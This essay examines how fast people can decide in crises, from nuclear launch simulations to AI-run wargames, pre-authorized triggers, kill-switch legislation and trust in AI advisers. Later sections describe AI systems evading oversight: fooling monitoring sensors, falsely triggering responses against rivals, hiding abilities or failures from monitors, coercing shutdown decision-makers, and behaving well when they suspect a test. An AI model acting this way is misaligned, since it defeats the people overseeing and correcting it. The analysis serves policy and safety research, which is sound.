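No president has received a confirmed warning of a nuclear attack, so the best evidence on how one might behave comes from simulations. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a Hamburg institute, built a virtual-reality experience called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the card that holds the president's codes. Participants are sworn in as president, learn that missiles are on their way and must decide whether to launch before the silos are destroyed. The journalist Julian Borger tried it for the Guardian and recalls in *'15 minutes to save the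 world'* (2021) that the most moderate of his three options would have killed at least five million people and the largest up to 45 million. He found it hard to concentrate on the details because people were shouting at him through an earpiece and from screens.

Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped develop the project. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The program quotes a New York Times description of a 15-minute window, while *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of her interview with Weiner, mentions seven minutes to decide. The longer figure may include the alarm and the briefing.

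Accounts of the results differ. In one, 90 percent of the 79 people in the controlled study chose a nuclear counter-strike. Riles puts the share at two-thirds and adds that people launched even after warnings that the alarm might be false. Kütt told Borger that most participants picked an escalatory option and very few declined to respond. The percentages may describe different groups, because the project consisted of an experiment and two controlled observations (Weiner 2024, *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*).

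The Princeton programme expected results in 2024. In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) have archived transcripts of what participants did and said afterwards, with public release set for December 2025. The archive's description gives no totals, so neither the 79 nor the 90 percent figure has a firm published source, although in all the accounts a majority launched.

Weiner concludes that the results cast doubt on whether any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making. The participants were not presidents, and they knew that nobody would die. The accounts give no results for people who had an hour instead of a few minutes, so the launches can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

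### Choosing from a menu

Surveys suggest that the list of options matters too. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a 2017 study in which the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would use a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. About 56 percent approved a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 percent approved one that would kill two million.

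Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and three colleagues then offered both strikes together, along with the choice of not striking. More people chose the smaller strike, including some who would have refused a strike if it had been the only one on offer. A toll of 100,000 looked moderate next to two million deaths, a pattern marketers call the decoy effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports these survey experiments, which had nearly 3,000 American participants.

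Weiner gave some people only a choice of strikes and others the same list with "don't launch" added. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Many of those who switched would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner thinks these people wanted to refuse all along but did not have the presence of mind to reject the list. Another possibility is that people take a listed option as a sign that the experts who wrote the list consider it respectable.

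In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. This would cost almost nothing, and if the list is the main problem, it would help more than a few extra minutes would. Survey respondents are influenced by the list even though they face nothing like the pressure of the simulation.

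This evidence suggests that a few minutes are enough to choose from a prepared list, but perhaps not to ask whether the list is right or the alarm is real. Weiner's simulation and surveys can't show whether people could judge an alarm in that time, because they gave people little or nothing to check it against. Petrov had radars and years of technical knowledge, while a president on a conference call has only what his officers tell him.

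### How far the comparison with openings holds

Nuclear command is close to the fastest way a human institution can make an important decision. A government that could notice, decide and act within 25 minutes would catch about 98 percent of openings in the invented exponential pattern, where they last a day on average, and all of them in the heavy-tailed pattern. It would still miss any opening that closed as fast as a stock trade.

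Deciding on a nuclear launch within minutes required satellites, radars, permanent staff, regular drills, a single decision-maker and a list of options written long in advance. Governments could prepare all this because they were planning for one event and knew roughly what it would look like. Nobody knows what an opening in a rivalry among AI systems will look like. The deadline for acting on one would also be vaguer, because physics fixes a missile's flight time but not how long an opening lasts.

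The most serious difference between nuclear launch on warning and rivalry among AI systems is the value of doing nothing. In all four false alarms, refusing to act was right, whatever the officers' reasons. In an AI rivalry, however, people who ignore an opportunity lose it. The president's veto is the most valuable judgment still possible at this speed, but it doesn't help people who need to act.

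The formula above still applies, with different numbers. Let C be the loss from acting on a staged opening and W the loss from ignoring a real one. If the transport ministry in the freight example would lose a quarter as much by acting on a fake offer as it would gain by acting on a genuine one, it should act whenever the offer is more than 20 percent likely to be real. People can therefore act on much weaker evidence than a president deciding whether to launch, provided that the first step risks little and can be reversed. Attacking a system that might hit back would raise C and move the threshold back towards the nuclear one.

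The record of false alarms also contains no real attacks, so we can use it to learn how often caution was right when a warning was false, but not how quickly people would recognize a true one. An institution that trained its staff only on these cases would become good at rejecting warnings.

### AI in nuclear command

Governments have promised to keep people in charge of the final decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, and Russia was not part of it.

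It also covers only the decision itself. AI could still sort the sensor data, estimate whether an attack is real and draft the options. A president with six minutes, three options and a machine's assessment of the threat would satisfy the statement. (Automation bias is a further problem.)

AI could also give the president more time. If software cut NORAD's assessment from three minutes to ten seconds, a president facing a 12-minute missile would have nearly six minutes instead of three. But the officers who exposed the false alarm of 1979 spent six minutes on checks, so the extra time helps only if the software is at least as good at detecting false data as they were. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear command brings both opportunities and risks, and they returned to the subject in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026) as armed forces used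 more AI. The European Leadership Network (2026), a security think tank, warns that AI will arrive alongside deepfakes, cyber attacks and weapons against satellites, any of which could corrupt a warning.

States also have a reason to remove people from the decision. Experiments in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems reduce human control. Giving commanders launch authority in advance, or using a semi-automatic system like Russia's Perimeter, offers a similar advantage and avoids the time pressure by making most of the decision beforehand.

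### Language models and deadlines

Researchers have begun to put AI models in the president's position. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the 21 simulated nuclear crises that Vision of Humanity described. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models did not see, with 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

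Nine games had no stated time limit and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between the two conditions. Its median peak escalation score was 175 (nuclear posturing) in the open-ended games and 900 (beyond the threat of a strategic strike) in the games with a deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline, while Claude won all six of its open-ended games and two of its six with a deadline.

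GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out war. Payne writes in his main text that it had chosen lesser actions, scored 950 and 725, and that a rule simulating accidents raised them to 1,000, the score for all-out war, though some of his notes describe the all-out wars as choices. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

A deadline in these games was a final turn after which the result stood, and it did not give the models less time to think. Over 329 turns they produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 2,400 a turn. That is three times as many words as Kennedy's advisers spoke in their recorded meetings on the Cuban missile crisis. The study therefore didn't test judgment within minutes, but it suggests that a model facing a last chance to avoid defeat may become far more aggressive. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully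 separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario.

Critics on LessWrong went further, objecting in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that the game rewarded aggression and that its accident rule forced some of the escalation, yet the models' deliberate choices stopped short of attacking population centres in more than 95 percent of games. The sample is also small, and by late 2026 the companies had replaced all three models. Payne had no human players for comparison either, though he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, reached a less alarming conclusion from an exercise with 15 human players and follow-up AI simulations. It found that a conventional war over Taiwan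 could lead to a limited nuclear war, but that this would not automatically become an all-out exchange.

In Payne's study, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. If real AI rivals behaved like this, a leading system that had been weakened would be unlikely to offer people anything, and people would have to take what they could.

The other finding is that a reputation for restraint can mislead rivals. After GPT-5.2 held back turn after turn, Claude and Gemini predicted that it would continue to do so, and they lost when it struck near the deadline. In one game it kept its actions restrained for 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign on the 19th. People who judged a losing AI system by its past restraint could make the same mistake, most likely when the system's last chance to recover was about to pass.

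## Responses authorized in advance

A president with six minutes to decide can choose from a list of strikes only because officers wrote the list long before. Governments could make more of the decision in advance by settling what to do before an opening appears and letting a stated condition trigger the action. This might answer premise 4, the claim that people give up their judgment when they act faster, because they would use that judgment earlier, while they have time.

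A response authorized in advance has a trigger, an action, people who may stop it, and a way to undo it. Suppose the transport ministry in the freight example orders its depots to switch to manual control if the AI system running the network sends no signal for ten minutes. The silence is the trigger and the switch is the action. The minister can call it off by telephone, and the depots can undo it by reconnecting the system.

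In delegation, a machine also chooses what to do. A ministry that told an AI system to watch the rivalry and seize any advantage would be delegating. Advance authorization is harder to distinguish from delegation when the condition for acting needs interpreting. If the order applies "when the system is seriously weakened", and an AI model judges whether that has happened, the model is making the decision that matters.

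### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have well-documented triggers for halting trading. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent the market closes for the day. The two lower thresholds don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 percent threshold halted trading at 9:34 a.m. on the 9th, 9:35 on the 12th, 9:30 on the 16th and 12:56 p.m. on the 18th. The market opens at 9:30, so on the 16th trading stopped almost as soon as it began. The index closed below the halt level on the first three days and recovered slightly on the fourth. The halts gave people time to think but didn't reverse the falls.

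A separate rule, adopted after the Flash Crash, covers individual shares. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The limit moves with the price, so a share that falls slowly can fall a long way without a pause.

China's circuit-breaker rule lasted four days. From 4 January 2016, trading paused for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 percent and stopped for the day at 7 percent. On 7 January the pause came about 12 minutes after the opening, and the market closed within a couple of minutes of reopening. Investors had apparently rushed to sell before the 7 percent limit ended trading. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

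### Nuclear orders given beforehand

In 1957 President Eisenhower secretly authorized some American commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if they could not reach him. Otherwise an enemy might have prevented retaliation by killing the president. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, was out of contact with Washington for part of every day. He passed the authority to lower commanders, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with him. Loss of contact, a condition meant for a catastrophe, was therefore routine, and the main safeguard was the officers' judgment about whether an attack was under way.

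Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement. A related plan, called Furtherance, authorized a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or he could not be reached. The plan applied no matter who had attacked, even if they had used only conventional weapons, and it did not require anyone to identify the attacker. In October 1968 Johnson instead approved a limited response against the responsible country.

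The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which Russia still operates, deals with the same fear. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described four steps. A senior official switches the system on in a crisis. Sensors then monitor ground shock, radiation and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detect one, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down. If the links are dead, it gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. Some accounts from the early 1990s describe a fully automatic launch, but more recent ones include these officers.

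Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader with an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. AI could have the same effect. A ministry whose depots will disconnect automatically in an emergency has less reason to disconnect them at the first rumour of trouble.

### Sanctions that return by default

Sanctions on Iran show how a response agreed beforehand can get around a veto. When the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, it included a "snapback" clause. Any party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its terms, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could normally veto new sanctions, but they could not block this return, because the United States, Britain or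 France could veto the resolution to keep the old ones lifted.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the 15 votes, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. The sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China called the process invalid.

Iran had exceeded the deal's limits since 2019, but the three governments waited about six years to start a process that then took a month. They waited because they hoped to save the deal, and they acted only weeks before the clause expired. The clause removed the need for agreement at the Council but did not speed up the decision to start the process.

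The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal left room for dispute over who could invoke it. The United States tried in 2020, but most Security Council members said it had lost the right by leaving the deal two years earlier.

### If-then commitments by AI companies

Several AI companies have made *if-then commitments*, which are promises that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, the company will have specified safeguards in place or else hold back the model. The company usually writes the condition, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed.

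A company can also rewrite its promise. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The exception applies when the race is closest, which is when a pause would hurt the company most.

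| Response | Trigger | Action | Who may stop it | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Index 7% below the last close | 15-minute stop | Nobody | Ends by itself |
| Single-share pause | Price at its limit for 15 seconds | Five-minute stop | Nobody | Ends by itself |
| Nuclear pre-delegation | Attack while the president is out of reach | Commander may use nuclear weapons | The commander | Impossible after use |
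| Perimeter | Signs of a nuclear strike and dead links | Duty officers may launch | Leaders beforehand, then the officers | Impossible after launch |
| Snapback | Notice from a party, then 30 days | Old sanctions return | The Council, if no permanent member vetoes | New resolution, open to veto |
| If-then commitment | Model shows a dangerous ability | Safeguards or a pause | The company | Company resumes work |

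Exchanges let a price feed trigger a trading halt automatically because a mistaken halt lasts only minutes. By most accounts, the nuclear arrangements leave the last step to a person because a launch can't be reversed.

### Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed something closer to nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project first. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyber attacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and possibly wider hostilities. Hendrycks has suggested one trigger, thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human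 involvement, a stage he expects to last months and be visible from outside.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, doubts that a state could use that trigger. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the limit a rival must not cross. The rival must need to cross the line to reach its goal, others must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is. Automated research comes so late that states would have little time to respond after spotting it. A developer could also approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. States could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

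MIRI also doubts that sabotage would work for long. Developers could restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In MIRI's limited experience with tabletop exercises, sabotage slowed American and Chinese projects but never stopped one.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a state could misread its rival. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, such as the one that let the Chinese company DeepSeek build its R1 model cheaply. Arnold adds that a state could spread false information to make its progress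 look slower than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

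A vague trigger may help deterrence, since a rival that can't tell where the line is may keep well away from it. But it saves little time, because somebody still has to decide whether the rival has crossed the line. That means a meeting, which a pre-authorized response was meant to avoid. MAIM could prepare governments to act without making them much quicker to decide. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would put the effort into resilience instead, which needs no trigger.

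### Government plans for loss of control

Governments have begun to plan for an AI system that escapes its operators' control. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyber attacks, according to The Strategist, an Australian security publication. National guidelines add severity levels and a four-phase response. In the United States, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

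The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down its AI system under certain conditions. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists conditions for such an order. Some are based on damage, such as ten deaths or $100 million in losses from unintended AI conduct. Others are based on behaviour, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding abilities from monitors. The damage conditions are easier to check but are met only after the harm has occurred. The behaviour conditions could be met earlier, but only if someone detects the behaviour.

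Even then, the secretary must consult other officials and choose a proportionate order, which the company carries out. The bill therefore settles in advance who may act but leaves the choice of action until later. It also excludes incidents during structured tests, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face began during such a test. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

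California may go further. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch* (2026). The panel also wants developers to show that they can shut down their models. Under the plan, an order would stay in force during appeals, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. That provision could matter more than the shutdown power itself, because a lawsuit could easily outlast the emergency. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

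Legal authority to respond doesn't guarantee that the response will work. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue that cutting the electricity would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. They concluded that even then, American officials could not do it quickly within the law. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues say current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

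A shutdown also does not reverse what the system has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment.

The power to shut systems down can outlast its purpose. According to the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Pennsylvania voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless legislators extend them, but only after the governor had used the power during the pandemic. The libertarian institute wants lawmakers to set objective triggers and time limits for AI emergencies in advance.

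### How often a trigger fires wrongly

As with nuclear warnings, even a very accurate trigger can be wrong most of the time if real events are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a computer checks every hour whether a rival AI system has been seriously weakened, and that each check has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so it fires wrongly about nine times a year. If one real event occurs each year and the computer catches it 90 percent of the time, the share of firings that are real is

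0.9 / (0.9 + 8.76) = about 9 percent.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the trigger does. By the formula used earlier for nuclear warnings, acting on a 9 percent chance is worthwhile only if a mistaken action would do less than about a tenth of the harm of ignoring a real event. Pausing large computer rentals for an hour might meet that condition, but bombing a data centre would not.

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms to about one in 114 years, if both have the error rates above. The trigger then catches 81 percent of real events, and the event is real 99 percent of the times it fires. These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently.

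The total number of false alarms also grows with the number of triggers. A government with 20 single-sensor triggers, each set to detect a different kind of opening, would get about 175 false alarms a year, or one every two days. Officials would probably start ignoring the alarms or switch off the triggers.

### Triggers that rivals know about

This arithmetic covers only accidental false alarms. A rival AI system could also cause them deliberately, at a time that suited it. If a system learned to fool both sensors and did so once a month, there would be 12 false firings a year, and the share of firings that were real would fall from 99 percent to about 6 percent.

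An AI system might deliberately trigger a response authorized in advance to turn it against a competitor. If a government has arranged to cut the power of any AI system that attacks the grid, one system could attack the grid and leave evidence that points to another, and the government would then disable the wrong one. Sanctions or a missile strike authorized in advance could be misdirected in the same way. A system could also set off a trigger repeatedly until people disabled the trigger, and then take the action it had planned.

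A system trying to avoid the response would stay just below the threshold, as a slowly falling share does. It could also interfere with the people and equipment the trigger relies on. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could falsify its monitoring data, persuade or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. They argue that an adversary would try to make several safeguards fail at once, so such a failure would not be bad luck.

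Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder for a system to stay just below it. Suppose a government will act when one system controls too much of a country's computing capacity. If the threshold is known to be 30 percent, the system can safely stop at 29. If officials pick a threshold at random between 20 and 30 percent and tell nobody, a system that grows to 25 percent has an even chance of triggering the response. But officials would have to keep the secret from systems that may be very good at breaking into networks, and a hidden threshold conflicts with the objective, publicly checkable one that Cato wants. Secrecy would also weaken deterrence somewhat. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, found it paradoxical that the government kept pre-delegation secret, because the policy could discourage an attack on Washington only if the enemy knew about it.

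A better protection is to choose actions that help people no matter who set off the trigger. If the freight system's signal disappears, switching the depots to manual control protects the ministry whether the cause was a fire, a rival's attack or a trick. A mistake would make some deliveries late. An order to cut a particular system's power is much easier to exploit, because it helps only if the right system has been identified.

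### Openings that people can describe in advance

A weakened leader is probably the easiest opening to prepare for. A collapse in a data centre's electricity demand could automatically put large computer rentals on hold until a person approves them. This would keep the leader weak for longer while people decided what to do, though it would not make anyone's gain permanent. Open conflict is also fairly easy to prepare for, since failing services can trigger a switch to manual control at depots, hospitals and power stations.

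Changes of alliance are much harder to authorize in advance, because nobody can list every offer a system might make. People can still decide beforehand how much authority their negotiators have. Britain neglected to do this in 1939, when its delegate reached Moscow without written authority. Chatham House also recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements so that decision-makers in an AI crisis don't have to negotiate from scratch.

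In the freight example, the ministry missed the offer's ten-day deadline by two days after officials spent five days agreeing on an answer. Ministers could have authorized their officials in advance to accept any offer that returned physical control of the network without requiring an attack on anyone. If the officials then needed one day to check that the offer was genuine, the response would have taken eight days instead of twelve. A demand that the ministry also cut power to the rival would fall outside this authorization, and officials would again need five days to agree on an answer.

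## Relying on AI advisers to keep pace

Officials can't authorize an answer in advance to an offer nobody foresaw. An AI adviser could read such an offer as soon as it arrived, compare it with what is known about the system that made it, and recommend a reply within seconds. The ministry in the freight example spent five of its ten days agreeing on an answer, so it would have had good reason to want an AI adviser.

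The main objection is that people who depend on such an adviser face a *delegation trap*:

1. Without AI advice, people miss openings that close quickly.
2. When advice arrives at that speed, people cannot check it in time.
3. Advice that nobody checks in effect makes the decision.
4. The adviser may be mistaken, or may favour one of the rivals.

People therefore either miss the opening or lose control of the response.

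The trap is mostly a problem of trust. If people knew that an adviser was competent and loyal, they would lose little by leaving a decision to it for an afternoon, because it would do roughly what they would have done with more time.

### Advice that people can check

Openings that last for weeks, like some of those in the 2026 war with Iran, leave time to decide without a machine. AI helps most when there is too much information for people to sort through. Before that war, about twenty people in an American army corps used the Maven system to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*

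Checking an answer is also often much quicker than finding it. Suppose an adviser searches the wiring plans of 400 freight depots and reports that they all depend on one relay station. Engineers might need a month to discover this, but they could confirm it in an hour. The ministry could then act on advice that it had checked but could not have produced in time.

Officials can't check some AI advice by inspecting it. An adviser might predict that a rival system will keep its promise, or that it won't retaliate, and give reasons that no official can follow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described the same problem using the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with incomprehensible physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse such proposals and give up every option they don't understand.

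An AI adviser's silence is harder to check than its warnings, because a warning can come with evidence, while silence may mean that the adviser found nothing, missed something or hid it. An adviser that favoured a particular system could help it by not reporting its failures. Officials could test for this by staging faults. If they staged 50 and the adviser reported 45, they could estimate that it fails to report about a tenth of faults of that kind. However, a disloyal adviser might recognize the staged faults and report all of them.

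### How people treat machine recommendations

Whether people check advice also depends on how willing they are to doubt a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. They then received a recommendation that was correct or incorrect at random and was described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. Most were allowed to change their answer.

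After receiving AI advice, people who knew the least about AI changed their answers an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. But the pattern suggests that a little familiarity with AI makes people more willing to defer to it, and many officials would have about that much when they start working with an AI adviser.

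In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the civilians switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. In trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were about 18 and 8 percent after adjustment for differences between the groups.

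The cadets' training may explain the gap, but they were also better at identifying aircraft from the start. In untimed practice they identified 77 percent correctly, while the civilians managed 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Many civilians may have been right to trust the adviser more than themselves. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

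Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, though some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

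The experiment could not test for errors in which people overlook something because the machine raises no alarm. Those are the errors that matter most when officials rely on an AI to notice openings.

### Patriot and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews trusted their system when it was wrong, the opposite mistake to the Vincennes crew's. On 22 March the system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the crew followed the system's recommendation and fired in what they thought was self-defence. Another crew later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

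These were two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory. In the other nine, the units successfully engaged ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, so Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. As with nuclear warnings, a large share of the alarms were false even though the error rate was very low.

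Hawley found that the crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question, mostly through routine drills. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached the people who trained the crews. He mostly blamed decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding uses the Patriot and Vincennes cases to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. If either is right, teaching operators to be more sceptical would solve only part of the problem.

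Formal human control didn't solve the problem either. According to Breaking Defense, the F/A-18 shootdown came after the Army had introduced measures intended to put people firmly in control. A 2017 Breaking Defense article quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". His conclusion, which rests on combat experience, is close to the third step of the delegation trap.

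Patriot crews also had little to check the machine against, unlike the NORAD officers in 1979. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be very much alone on the battlefield, in some cases with a weak link even to its own battalion headquarters. An official with an AI adviser would have the same problem unless someone had already set up a separate source of information.

The evidence from Gaza is disputed. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers using Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Its sources put the system's error rate at about 10 percent, while *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives 10 to 20 percent. Such a check would miss nearly every man the system had wrongly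 marked. The Israeli army said its rules required analysts to examine targets independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, consider the accounts of seconds-long reviews likely incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, people exercised their judgment mostly when they set that level, much as ministers do when they write a trigger in advance. Whether or not the reviews took only seconds, the officer reviewing an individual target may have had little left to decide.

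AI agents ask for approval far more often than a missile battery does. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about a fifth of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than two-fifths. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This may be sensible for software work, where people can usually undo a mistake, but it would be much riskier for an official dealing with a hostile system.

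### Whether present advisers deserve trust

An AI adviser can give disastrous advice even if it favours no one. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena gave three current AI models from different companies a position in a share and a fake headline about it. All three sold everything. They did the same after reading the fake press release that briefly cut $2.2 billion from Emulex's market value in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 trading agents that made decisions as these models did, one fake headline caused a crash in every run.

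A rival AI system could mislead a government's adviser in the same way, by planting false reports where the adviser would read them. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found that none both traced a report's origin and compared it with other sources before acting. Those were academic designs, so a government might well build a more careful system.

People can also talk an AI into bad decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and employees persuaded it to offer steep discounts. Claude did much better some months later, with improved models and a second AI agent as its "CEO". But when the same system, including the "CEO", ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

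Loyalty is harder to test than competence. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the tests run before the model's release in 2025, the model sometimes remarked that it might be in a test. A disloyal model with that ability could behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good results would be weaker evidence of loyalty than they appear. These tests also cover ordinary work rather than a struggle among AI powers.

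### Comparing and auditing advisers

People could ask several advisers and act only when most of them agree. If each of five advisers is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Shared training data and sources make independence unlikely. The three models in Wang and Saxena's experiment came from different companies, and all treated the same headline as true.

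Wang and Saxena also cite research in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. In the standard formula for averaging estimates whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, n advisers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ten are worth 1.4, ρ is about 0.68, and a hundred such advisers would still be worth less than 1.5. The figure comes from one group of forecasters tuned in a particular way, so other advisers could do better. A second adviser with different sensors would probably add more than ten that read the same reports.

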